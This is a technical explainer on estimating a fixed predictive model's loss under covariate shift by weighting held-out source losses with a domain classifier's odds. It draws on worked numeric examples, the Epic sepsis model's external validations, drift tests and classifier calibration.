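# Estimating a deployed model's loss under covariate shift with a domain classifier

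## What is being estimated, and from what data?

A predictive model's test score measures how well it does on inputs like those in the test data. In deployment, the inputs often come from a different setting, such as another hospital or a later year, and the model may do better or worse on them. Comparing its predictions with the true outcomes, or labels, would measure this directly, but labels often arrive late or never. The loss in deployment can instead be estimated from the old test data and the new inputs. A second model, called a domain classifier, is trained to distinguish the old inputs from the new ones. Its outputs are used to weight each old test example, with larger weights for examples that look more like the new inputs. The estimate is the weighted average of the old test losses.

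### A model that did worse outside

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores against the records of 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give 0.5. The model raised alerts for 18% of the hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

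*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside validations and got 0.65, whereas it reports that Epic's own studies at three sites had given 0.76 to 0.83. The outside results varied widely between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives their range as 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

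Differences between patients seem to be part of the explanation. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Reweighting old test data might capture this kind of change in the mix of patients.

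The labels also differed. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, with Epic using only billing codes. Reweighting Epic's test patients cannot correct for that difference. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one locally trained model against three common definitions on 198,494 encounters and found that its performance varied substantially between them. It is hard to tell from these figures how much of Epic's gap came from differences in patients and how much from differences in labels.

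The second version of Epic's sepsis model has done better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But every site had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so the four scores come from four somewhat different models and don't measure how one unchanged model performs across sites.

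### The quantity and the data

Let f be a fixed model, not retrained between testing and deployment, and let ℓ be a loss function, which turns a prediction and a true label into a penalty. The penalty might be 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, or the squared error if the model predicts amounts. The training and test data came from the source distribution, whose inputs have density p. The model is now used on data from the target distribution, whose inputs have density q. The evaluator has a labelled sample from the source that was not used to train f, and an unlabelled sample of inputs from the target.

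A model's risk is its expected loss on a distribution:

R_p = E_p[ℓ(f(X), Y)] on the source, and R_q = E_q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] on the target.

The quantity to estimate is the loss degradation, R_q − R_p. The average loss on the held-out source sample estimates R_p directly, so nearly all the difficulty is in estimating R_q. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. With the 0-or-1 loss, R_p is 0.30, R_q is 0.39 and the degradation is 0.09. Cai and colleagues could compute this because they had some labels from Maryland, but here the task is to estimate it without those labels. The degradation can also be negative, if the new inputs are easier.

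The sepsis figures are not degradations in this strict sense, because they are AUROCs. An AUROC compares pairs of patients instead of averaging one loss per patient, and a drop in AUROC does not correspond to a particular rise in R.

The evaluator needs f only to make predictions on the labelled source examples. Once those predictions are converted to losses, the method no longer uses f. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) therefore allows f to be a deep network, an ensemble or a language model that outputs scores, and allows any fixed loss. Not needing access to f's internals matters for proprietary models like Epic's, which a hospital can run but not inspect. However, the method needs both the labelled test set, which the vendor usually has, and the new inputs, which the hospital has.

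The requirement that the labelled source data be held out is easy to underrate. A model normally has a lower loss on its own training examples than on fresh examples from the same distribution, because it has partly fitted their accidents. Suppose someone takes the training loss for R_p and later compares it with the true loss on the target. The difference is then

(R_q − R_p) + (R_p − training loss),

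and the second bracket is overfitting. It would be there if the inputs had not changed at all, yet it looks like damage from the shift.

Weighting the training examples does not help estimate the deployed model's loss. If the model has memorised its training data, its loss on every training example is zero. Any weighted average of those losses is also zero, so the estimated degradation is zero however much the inputs have shifted.

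Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, split the data into parts, train on all but one, and weight losses only on the part left out. They prove that leaving out one example at a time gives an unbiased estimate of the target risk for a training set one example smaller. The proof holds for any loss function and learning method, but it assumes the ratio q(x)/p(x) is known, which it never is in practice.

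### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels is the product of the distribution of the inputs and the distribution of the labels given the inputs, and either of these can change.

Under covariate shift, the input distributions p(x) and q(x) differ, but the probability of each label given x stays the same. *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) mentions a spam filter trained on public collections of email and used by someone whose mail looks quite different. This is covariate shift if the public and the user would agree on whether any given message is spam.

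Under conditional shift, which many authors call concept shift or concept drift, the distribution of labels given the inputs changes. A model that predicts house prices from floor area and district will predict prices that are too low after a boom, even if the same houses come up for sale. A hospital's sepsis model has a similar problem when the definition of sepsis changes, because the same chart can then get a different label. Cai and colleagues list changed measurement errors, changed behaviour and unrecorded factors among the causes.

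In label shift, the reverse of covariate shift, the share of each label changes but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. For example, more patients have influenza in winter, but it produces the same symptoms. Some papers, including *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024), call this target shift, with "target" meaning the label.

Label shift generally violates the covariate shift condition, because changing how common a label is also changes the chance of that label given the same inputs. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have both fever and a cough. If 2% of the patients in a waiting room have flu, about 14% of those with both symptoms have it. If 20% of the patients have flu, about 67% of those with both symptoms have it.

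Cai and colleagues point out that real deployments usually mix these kinds of shift. The kind of shift also depends on what the inputs record. If the flu model's inputs included how common flu was that week, the waiting-room example could become covariate shift again. Similarly, Zadrozny (2004) notes in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* that when medical outcomes exist only for treated patients, the inputs have to include whatever the doctors used to choose whom to treat, even if it has no direct bearing on the outcome.

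### Two assumptions

Target inputs alone carry no information about loss. For a classifier f with two possible labels and the 0-or-1 loss, the true label could agree with f's prediction on every target input, making R_q 0, or disagree on every one, making R_q 1. The evaluator's labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs would be the same in both cases, so neither more unlabelled inputs nor a better algorithm could distinguish them. Estimating R_q therefore requires an assumption about how the target's missing labels relate to the source labels.

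The assumption that does this is covariate shift itself, now taken as a claim about the world and not just as a name for a kind of change: the distribution of labels given inputs is the same in the source and the target. It follows that the conditional loss μ(x), the model's expected loss at input x, is the same in both. The loss degradation then becomes

R_q − R_p = ∫ μ(x) [q(x) − p(x)] dx.

In words, the loss rises when inputs on which the model does badly become more common. The formula also shows why a visible change in the inputs is weak evidence of harm. If μ is about the same everywhere, q can differ greatly from p with little effect on the loss, whereas even a modest shift toward inputs on which the model fails badly can raise the loss substantially.

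Labelled source data give information about μ(x) only at inputs that occur in the source. Estimation therefore requires overlap, which means that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source, or p(x) > 0 wherever q(x) > 0. If the source hospital treats only adults and the target hospital also treats children, a child's chart may well carry the same label in either place, but no source example shows how the model does on children. The source may also contain inputs that never occur in the target, which waste labels but do no other harm. Ulichney and Coston require a somewhat stronger condition, that q(x)/p(x) stay below some fixed number, so that no kind of input is enormously more common in the target than in the source.

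The evaluator has inputs from both the source and the target, so they should be able to detect at least gross violations of overlap, which concerns only inputs. Covariate shift is harder to check because it concerns the target's labels. Ulichney and Coston note that it cannot be tested directly with the data available in this setting, so the evaluator has to argue for it from knowledge of how the labels are produced.

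### Where the idea comes from

Survey statisticians worked on this problem first. When some people are more likely than others to end up in a sample, a plain average over the sample misrepresents the population. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson published a general technique for such samples. Their estimator, described in the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling*, weights each sampled unit by one over its probability of selection, so a person with a one-in-ten chance of selection represents ten people.

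A survey designer knows those probabilities, but in observational medicine nobody does. In *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) showed that adjusting for the probability that a patient receives a treatment, given the patient's recorded characteristics, is enough to remove the bias due to all of those characteristics. A domain classifier's output is a similar probability, with "belongs to the target sample" in place of "receives the treatment".

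Kimura and Hino trace the current form of the covariate shift assumption to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who in 2000 proposed weighting training examples by q(x)/p(x) when fitting models. Zadrozny later argued that correction matters more when evaluating models, because an average loss always depends on the mix of inputs, while some learning methods, given enough data, produce the same model whatever the mix.

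She illustrated the correction on records of donors to a charity, keeping each low-income donor with probability 0.3 and each high-income donor with probability 0.9. Over 1,000 such draws, the plain average donation was consistently too high, while the weighted averages centred on the true 15.62, with slightly more spread. She knew the selection probabilities because she had set them, but for real cases she suggested training a classifier to estimate them. Sugiyama and colleagues published their cross-validation method three years later.

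Bickel and colleagues, also aiming to train models, showed that with separate samples of training and test inputs, the ratio of p and q can be computed from the output of a single classifier that distinguishes the two samples, without modeling either density. Earlier work had often estimated p and q separately and then divided, which is hard when an input has many features.

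## How does a classifier's output become an estimate of the rise in loss?

The importance weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), links a domain classifier's output to the rise in loss. It measures how much more common an input is in the target than in the source, and we can compute it from the classifier's output with a short calculation.

A small example is enough to follow every step. Suppose inputs come in only two groups, A and B. In the source, 80% of inputs belong to A and 20% to B. In the target, 40% belong to A and 60% to B. In both places the model gets 5% of A and 25% of B wrong, so with the 0-or-1 loss its conditional loss μ is 0.05 on A and 0.25 on B. Then

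R_p = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.09

R_q = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.17

and the loss degradation is 0.08. With two groups, the evaluator could simply count how many inputs fall in each. Real inputs, such as patient charts with hundreds of entries, hardly ever repeat, so the classifier has to take the place of counting.

### The target risk as a weighted source risk

By definition, R_q averages the loss over the target's inputs and, at each input, over the labels that input can have in the target:

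R_q = ∫ Σ_y ℓ(f(x), y) q(y|x) q(x) dx.

Without target labels, the evaluator cannot learn q(y|x). Covariate shift removes this obstacle, because it makes q(y|x) equal to p(y|x), the distribution that produced the source labels:

R_q = ∫ Σ_y ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) q(x) dx.

This is still an average over target inputs. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns it into an average over source examples. Overlap permits the division, since p(x) is then above zero wherever q(x) is:

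R_q = ∫ Σ_y ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] dx = E_p[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)].

If overlap fails, inputs that occur only in the target drop out of the last integral without warning, so the weighted average covers only the rest of the target.

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, take these steps in a different order. They start with the ratio of the joint distributions, q(x, y)/p(x, y), and use the covariate shift assumption to reduce it to q(x)/p(x). This order makes it easier to see the problem under conditional shift, where the correct weight also depends on the label and that dependence cannot be estimated from unlabelled target inputs.

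In the example, the weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 on A and 0.6/0.2 = 3 on B. The weighted source risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.17, which equals the target risk.

### From the classifier's output to the weight

Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, point out that the weight requires only a probability, and that many established methods can estimate a probability given many features.

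Put n_p source inputs and n_q target inputs into one pool. By Bayes' rule, an input x drawn from the pool came from the target sample with probability

π(x) = n_q q(x) / [n_q q(x) + n_p p(x)].

The probability that it came from the source sample, 1 − π(x), has the same denominator, with n_p p(x) on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves the odds, π(x)/(1 − π(x)) = (n_q/n_p) × q(x)/p(x). Hence

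w(x) = (n_p/n_q) × π(x)/(1 − π(x)).

Some papers, including that of Morrison and colleagues, mark the source as 1 instead of the target, which turns the odds upside down.

Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 source inputs and 500 target inputs, in exactly the proportions given above. A classifier that reproduces the proportions in the pool then gives these figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
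| Source inputs | 800 | 200 |
| Target inputs | 200 | 300 |
| π | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Odds, π/(1 − π) | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Weight (odds × 1,000/500) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Conditional loss | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The factor n_p/n_q corrects for how many inputs the evaluator collected from each distribution. With 5,000 target inputs instead of 500, π would rise to about 0.71 on A and 0.94 on B, although neither distribution had changed. The odds would be ten times larger and the factor ten times smaller, so the weights would still be 0.5 and 3. Morrison and colleagues similarly note that when someone draws the two samples separately, the pool does not show what share of real patients belongs to the target population, but the data still determine the target risk.

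Leaving out the factor n_p/n_q can reverse the conclusion. Weights of 0.25 and 1.5 give an estimated target risk of 0.085, slightly below the source risk of 0.09, so the evaluator would report a small improvement instead of a rise of 0.08. It is also easy to apply the factor when it isn't needed. Many software packages can treat the two samples as equally large during training, and the odds are then already the weights. Multiplying them by n_p/n_q would double the estimate to 0.34.

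### The procedure

The whole calculation takes six steps:

1. Run the model f on the held-out labelled source examples and record the loss ℓ_i on each.
2. Pool the source inputs with the target inputs, without their labels Y. Mark each source input 0 and each target input 1.
3. Train a classifier to predict the mark from the input, and obtain its probability π(x_i) for every source input. The probabilities have to be accurate as probabilities (calibrated), and each should come from a classifier that did not train on that input (cross-fitting).
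4. Convert each probability to a weight, w_i = (n_p/n_q) × π(x_i)/(1 − π(x_i)).
5. Average the source losses with these weights to estimate R_q.
6. Subtract the ordinary average of the source losses, which estimates R_p.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) obtains its weights in this way and also uses them to estimate AUROC and the F1 score, neither of which is an average of per-example losses. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) uses two labelled sources, one with a few reliable labels and one with many cheap ones. Each source differs from the target in its own way, so the paper fits a separate classifier for each to get separate weights.

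Step 5 allows two kinds of average. The plain estimator divides by the number of source examples, and the self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights:

plain: (1/n_p) Σ w_i ℓ_i

self-normalised: Σ w_i ℓ_i / Σ w_i

True weights average 1 over the source distribution, because E_p[w] = ∫ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] dx = ∫ q(x) dx = 1. In the example, the weights sum to 800 × 0.5 + 200 × 3 = 1,000, so the two estimators have the same denominator and both give 0.17.

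The plain and self-normalised estimates differ when the weights in the sample do not average 1. Suppose the evaluator knows the exact weights, but the 1,000 source examples happen to include 225 from B instead of 200. (Random sampling gives 225 or more about one time in 40.) The weights then sum to 1,062.5. The plain estimate is 0.188 and the self-normalised one is 0.177, so dividing by the sum of the weights removes more than half of the error.

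The reason is clearest for a model whose loss is 0.1 on every input, because no change in the inputs can alter its risk. The self-normalised estimate is 0.1 whatever the weights are, but the plain estimate on this sample is 0.106, so the evaluator would report an increase in loss that is impossible for this model. The plain estimate can also put an error rate above 1, while the self-normalised estimate always stays between the smallest and largest observed loss. Any constant factor in the weights cancels in the self-normalised estimate, so forgetting n_p/n_q does not change it.

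The plain estimator has the advantage of being unbiased when the weights are exact, as Kouw and Loog prove. The self-normalised estimator has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. But with small samples, an unbiased estimator can still be too low most of the time. Kouw and Loog drew 10,000 data sets at each of several sample sizes from a source whose single input varied less than the target's. With two examples per data set, about twice as many estimates fell below the average as above it. Inputs with large weights are rare in the source, so most small samples miss them and give too low a risk, while a few samples include one and give a risk that is much too high. The imbalance shrank as the samples grew.

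Weights from a fitted classifier are never exact, so the plain estimator loses its guarantee in practice anyway. The self-normalised version therefore looks like the better default. The average weight is still worth checking before dividing by it, since an average far from 1 signals a problem. For instance, omitting the factor n_p/n_q would make the average 0.5 in the example.

### Detecting a shift and measuring its harm

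Because the weights average 1, the loss degradation has a simple form:

R_q − R_p = E_p[wℓ] − E_p[w] E_p[ℓ] = Cov_p(w, ℓ).

The rise in loss is the covariance of weight and loss under the source distribution. In the example, it is 0.8 × (0.5 − 1) × 0.05 + 0.2 × (3 − 1) × 0.25 = −0.02 + 0.10 = 0.08.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) derives an equivalent formula for the drop in a classifier's accuracy. It uses the ratio of the joint distributions of inputs and labels, so it also holds under conditional shift, although inputs alone are then not enough to compute the ratio.

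A covariance is the product of a correlation and two standard deviations. In the example, the standard deviation of the weights is 1, the standard deviation of the conditional loss across source inputs is 0.08, and the correlation between weight and conditional loss is 1, because there are only two groups. A test that compares inputs responds only to how much the weights vary, because the other two quantities depend on the model, which the test doesn't use. Morrison and colleagues call features associated with the size of the model's error "prediction error modifiers". If none of these features changes its distribution, the source loss is still right for the target.

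Suppose a second shift changes which of two machines produces the inputs. Each input records its machine, which has no bearing on the loss. The old machine produced 80% of the source inputs and 40% of the target inputs, and the new machine produced the rest. On both machines, and in both distributions, 80% of inputs belong to A and 20% to B. A classifier that sees the machine will output 0.2 for the old one and 0.6 for the new one, with weights of 0.5 and 3. These outputs and weights are the same as for the change from A to B, so this shift is exactly as easy to detect. But the conditional loss averages 0.09 on either machine, so the covariance is zero and the risk stays at 0.09.

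The same change in the inputs can also help one model and hurt another. Suppose a second model has the losses swapped, 0.25 on A and 0.05 on B. Under the original shift from A to B, its risk falls from 0.21 to 0.13, while the first model's risk rises by 0.08. The inputs, the domain classifier and the weights are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from the inputs alone could give the correct change in risk for both models. Białek and colleagues criticize input drift monitoring in general because it shows neither the direction nor the size of the effect on performance.

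This happens with real data too. Nguyen and colleagues tested prior-fitted networks, which are pretrained models for tabular data, on 14 shifts. On Adult Income, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income, accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points after the shift. The shifted data came from women, fewer of whom had high incomes, so predictions of low income were right more often. Three standard detectors that compare the inputs before and after a shift still raised an alarm every time. They did well on most of the shifts that hurt accuracy, but they also raised an alarm nearly always on most of the shifts that didn't, so an alarm was weak evidence that accuracy had fallen.

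### What the classifier's accuracy does tell

A domain classifier's accuracy does at least measure how far apart the two input distributions are. The relevant distance is total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that the source and the target assign to any one set of inputs. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no inputs. In the example, the largest difference is for B, which has probability 0.2 in the source and 0.6 in the target, so TV is 0.4.

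Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of source inputs that the classifier gets right and the share of target inputs that it gets right. Suppose the classifier assigns a set T of inputs to the target and everything else to the source. If P(T) and Q(T) are the probabilities of T in the source and the target, its balanced accuracy is

½ [1 − P(T) + Q(T)] = ½ [1 + Q(T) − P(T)].

The best choice of T maximizes Q(T) − P(T). The maximum is TV, so the best achievable balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) states this as a folklore result, in terms of error instead of accuracy. In the example, the best classifier assigns B to the target. It is right on 80% of source inputs and 60% of target inputs, so its balanced accuracy is 0.7.

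TV also limits how much the risk can change. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and covariate shift holds, then R_q − R_p = ∫ μ(x) [q(x) − p(x)] dx. This integral is largest when μ is 1 wherever q exceeds p and 0 everywhere else, and it then equals TV. The same reasoning applies to a fall, so the risk can change by at most TV in either direction. Nguyen and colleagues give a limit of twice TV, which is looser than necessary. Twice TV is the sum of the probability that the target gains on some inputs and the equal amount it loses on others, but only one of the two can push the risk in a given direction.

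In the example, the limit is 0.4, five times the true change of 0.08. The limit allows for a model that is always right on A and always wrong on B, but the actual losses on the two groups differ by only 0.2. Multiplying TV by 0.2 gives the true change exactly in this example. To tighten the limit this way for real inputs, an evaluator would have to know the highest and lowest values of μ over all inputs, which is a strong requirement.

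A trained classifier's balanced accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV, because (1 + TV)/2 is the balanced accuracy of the best possible classifier. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, show that twice any classifier's balanced accuracy, minus 1, is at most TV. With samples of equal size, this bound falls short of TV by twice the classifier's excess error over the best classifier, according to *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024). A balanced accuracy of 0.55 therefore shows that TV is at least 0.1. It doesn't guarantee that the loss has hardly changed, which would require an upper bound on TV.

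The shortfall can be large. Suppose inputs have two yes-or-no features, and each is "yes" half the time in both distributions. The two features agree on 90% of inputs in the source and 10% in the target, so TV is 0.8. But a logistic regression with no interaction term outputs 0.5 for every input when the samples are equal in size, because neither feature differs on its own between the distributions. The evaluator would see chance accuracy and weights of 1 throughout, and would estimate no rise in loss.

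Michel and Näf also subtract a multiple of the standard error from the estimate to allow for sampling error. If the classifier in the running example had been trained on other data, leaving all 1,500 inputs for testing, this method would give a lower bound on TV of 0.36, with about 95% confidence. This is good evidence that the inputs have changed, but it still doesn't give an upper bound on the change in loss.

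Accuracy also depends on the cut-off, the probability above which the classifier assigns an input to the target. With 2,000 source inputs in the example instead of 1,000, π on B would be 0.43, and at the usual cut-off of one half the classifier would assign every input to the source. Its ordinary accuracy would be 80% and its balanced accuracy 50%, as if there were no shift. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) deals with unequal samples by moving the cut-off. The importance weights don't depend on a cut-off, because they use the probability itself. In the example, odds of 0.75 times 2,000/500 still give a weight of 3.

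Moving the cut-off can also help when the samples are the same size. Michel and Näf compared 10,000 draws from a 12-dimensional normal distribution with 10,000 draws from a copy in which 1% of the points came from a different distribution. A random forest found no significant difference with a cut-off of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.7, it singled out 75 points from the altered sample and 13 from the original, a split far too uneven to be chance.

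### Tests for drift

Statisticians used classifiers to compare samples before anyone applied them to monitoring. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, trace the idea to a 2003 paper by Jerome Friedman. In their version, one labels the two samples 0 and 1, shuffles them together, trains a classifier on one part, and tests whether its accuracy on the rest is higher than chance would explain. If the samples are the same size and come from the same distribution, each held-out prediction is like a coin toss, so the accuracy has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/(2√n) for n held-out inputs.

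They also give an approximate formula for the chance of detecting a real difference. With 100 held-out inputs, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.7, as in the running example with equal samples, detects the shift more than 99% of the time. The same is true for the harmless change of machines.

More data makes such tests more sensitive, but no more relevant to the model's loss. At the usual 5% level, an accuracy of about 52.6% is significant with 1,000 held-out inputs, and 50.3% is enough with 100,000. Michel and Näf recall Friedman's observation that two real samples almost never come from exactly the same distribution, so a flexible enough classifier with enough data will always find a difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the classifier's individual probabilities to see where the samples differ. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) builds its test on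 these probabilities, using the fact that the odds times a known constant equal the density ratio. This test and the weighted loss estimate start from the same numbers, but only the loss estimate combines them with the model's losses.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting shift in images, mostly using altered versions of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They trained a domain classifier on half of the data and tested whether its accuracy on the other half was better than chance. This method needed a lot of data, detecting 21% of the simulated shifts with 100 target images and 67% with 10,000. The best method overall compared the deployed model's output probabilities on source and target images, and detected 47% of the shifts with 100 target images and 79% with 10,000.

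Some of the shifts they detected were harmless. In a collection of photographs of objects on a turntable, they took the source images from one half of the rotation and the target images from the other. The tests easily detected the difference, but the model's accuracy did not fall. They even found a shift, also harmless, between the original training and test sets of MNIST, supposedly a random split of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

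To distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues proposed obtaining true labels for the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the target, and checking the model's accuracy on them. This worked in their experiments with far fewer labels than labelling every input would require, though they acknowledge that access to any true labels is a strong assumption. The model's accuracy on these inputs can also differ from its accuracy on the target as a whole. In the running example, the most confidently assigned inputs all belong to B, where the loss is 0.25, while the target risk is 0.17. The check is a reasonable warning, but in this example it would overstate the rise in loss by a factor of two.

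Later methods try to work without target labels. Detectron, which *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes, trains a second model to disagree with the deployed one on target inputs. Detectron flags the shift as harmful if the second model disagrees much more often than it could on source inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) lists two more recent approaches. Amoukou and colleagues train a model to predict the deployed model's errors and monitor those predictions. Prinster and colleagues use a running test that adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm for harmful ones.

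Nguyen and colleagues developed a detector related to Detectron. It briefly retrains the last layers of the deployed model to contradict the model's original predictions on the new inputs while staying correct on some labelled source examples, and it raises an alarm if doing both is unusually easy. It correctly raised no alarm on Adult Income, but it raised one at least 92% of the time on a hospital readmission data set where accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. They argue that no detector of this type can track harm perfectly, because it reacts to changes across all inputs, while accuracy depends only on changes among the inputs the model gets wrong. They suggest adding a signal tied to the density ratio on the model's mistakes. The weighted loss estimate already provides such a signal under covariate shift when labelled source data are available.

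## What makes a domain classifier good enough to supply weights?

The weighted loss estimate can be no better than its weights, which come from the classifier's odds, π/(1 − π). A classifier can be accurate at telling source from target and still get these odds wrong. In the running example, the correct outputs are 0.2 on A and 0.6 on B. With a cut-off of 0.5, a classifier that outputs 0.05 on A and 0.9 on B assigns every input to the same sample as before, so its accuracy is the same. But its weights are 0.11 and 18 instead of 0.5 and 3, and the self-normalised estimate of R_q is 0.245 instead of 0.17, which nearly doubles the apparent rise in loss. A classifier that outputs 0.3 and 0.51 also makes the same assignments, but its estimate of R_q is 0.126, which understates the rise by more than half.

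Errors in π matter most where π is close to 1. Moving π from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the odds from 1 to 1.04, but moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 raises them from 49 to 99. The slope of the odds is 1/(1 − π)², which is 4 at π = 0.50 and 2,500 at π = 0.98. With 1,000 source and 500 target inputs, the move from 0.98 to 0.99 raises an input's weight from 98 to 198. If the deployed model got that input wrong, the plain estimate of R_q would go up by 0.1, more than the true rise in the example. Near π = 0 the slope is about 1, so the same error has little effect.

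If ŵ is the estimated weight and w the true weight, the plain estimate has a bias of E_p[(ŵ − w)ℓ]. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, show that this is at most the largest possible loss times the average absolute error of the weights. The bound is pessimistic because weight errors uncorrelated with the loss add no bias when the average weight is right.

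Whether a classifier learns probabilities depends on its training loss. A training loss is proper if the true probability minimises its expected value. In group B, 60% of the pooled inputs come from the target, so the cross-entropy loss averages −0.6 log π − 0.4 log(1 − π), which is lowest at π = 0.6. Squared error is also lowest there. Absolute error averages 0.6 − 0.2π, which is lowest at π = 1, where the weight is infinite. Logistic regression and most neural network classifiers use cross-entropy, so an improper loss is rarely the problem. But a proper loss can still lead to wrong probabilities if the model cannot represent the right ones or has too little data.

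### Calibration

A domain classifier is calibrated if 30% of the inputs for which it outputs 0.3 came from the target sample, and likewise for every other output. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, note that many models, including neural networks, are not calibrated without further work. They address the deployed model's probabilities, which are hard to calibrate for a target without labels. A domain classifier is easier to calibrate because the evaluator knows which sample every input came from.

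The usual corrections use held-out inputs. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression whose only feature is the classifier's score. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It can correct a wider range of distortions than Platt scaling but needs more data. Its top step may also contain only target inputs, which again gives an output of 1 and an infinite weight. Either method would correct the overconfident classifier above, changing its outputs of 0.05 and 0.9 to 0.2 and 0.6, the proportions of inputs with those outputs that came from the target.

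In *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015) prove that calibrating a classifier's score recovers the true density ratio exactly if the score always rises or always falls with that ratio. They expect tree-based classifiers to do worse with small training sets, because these classifiers' scores change in steps that may not follow the ratio.

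Calibration alone is not enough. In the running example, a classifier that outputs one third for every input is perfectly calibrated, since a third of the pool came from the target. But all its weights are 1, so the estimate of R_q is 0.09. In general, a calibrated classifier gives each input the average of the true weights of all source inputs with the same output. The resulting error in the estimate of R_q is the average covariance between true weight and loss among source inputs that share an output. Giving inputs the same output therefore causes no error if they have the same true weight or the same loss.

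Expected calibration error, the standard summary of miscalibration, is also a poor guide here. It sorts outputs into bins and averages the gap between predicted and actual frequency, weighting each bin by its number of inputs. If 2% of inputs get 0.99 where 0.98 is correct, and all other outputs are right, the error is only 0.0002, but every weight in that bin is about twice as large as it should be. It's better to look directly at the top of the calibration curve, though there may be too few inputs there to tell 0.98 from 0.99. With 100 inputs in the bin, the evaluator would expect two source inputs if the true value is 0.98 and one if it is 0.99.

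### A model of the wrong shape

Suppose the input is a single number, normally distributed around 0 in both places, with a variance of 1 in the source and 1.5 in the target. The logarithm of the true weight is then

log w(x) = x²/6 − 0.20,

which is quadratic in x. Logistic regression on x alone can represent only a straight line, and because both distributions are symmetric around 0, the best line is flat. All weights equal 1, however much data the evaluator collects. If the deployed model's expected squared error at x happens to be x², the true risk rises from 1 to 1.5, and the estimate shows no rise at all. Calibration doesn't help, because a constant output is already calibrated.

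Adding x² as a feature solves the problem completely in this case. If the two distributions differed only in their means, the log-ratio would be linear and the original model would be exactly right. With several features, differences in variance and correlation require adding squares and products of the features. We can rarely tell from real inputs which terms to add, which is the main argument for flexible classifiers such as boosted trees or neural networks.

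### Overfitting and cross-fitting

A flexible classifier can memorise its training data. If every input is unique, a fully grown decision tree outputs 0 for each source input it trained on. All the weights are then 0, so the plain estimate of R_q is 0 and the self-normalised one is 0 divided by 0. This failure is easy to notice. Milder overfitting is more dangerous because the estimate looks reasonable. If the classifier outputs about 0.01 for all of its source training inputs, the self-normalised weights are nearly equal. The estimate is then close to the source risk, and the evaluator concludes that nothing has changed.

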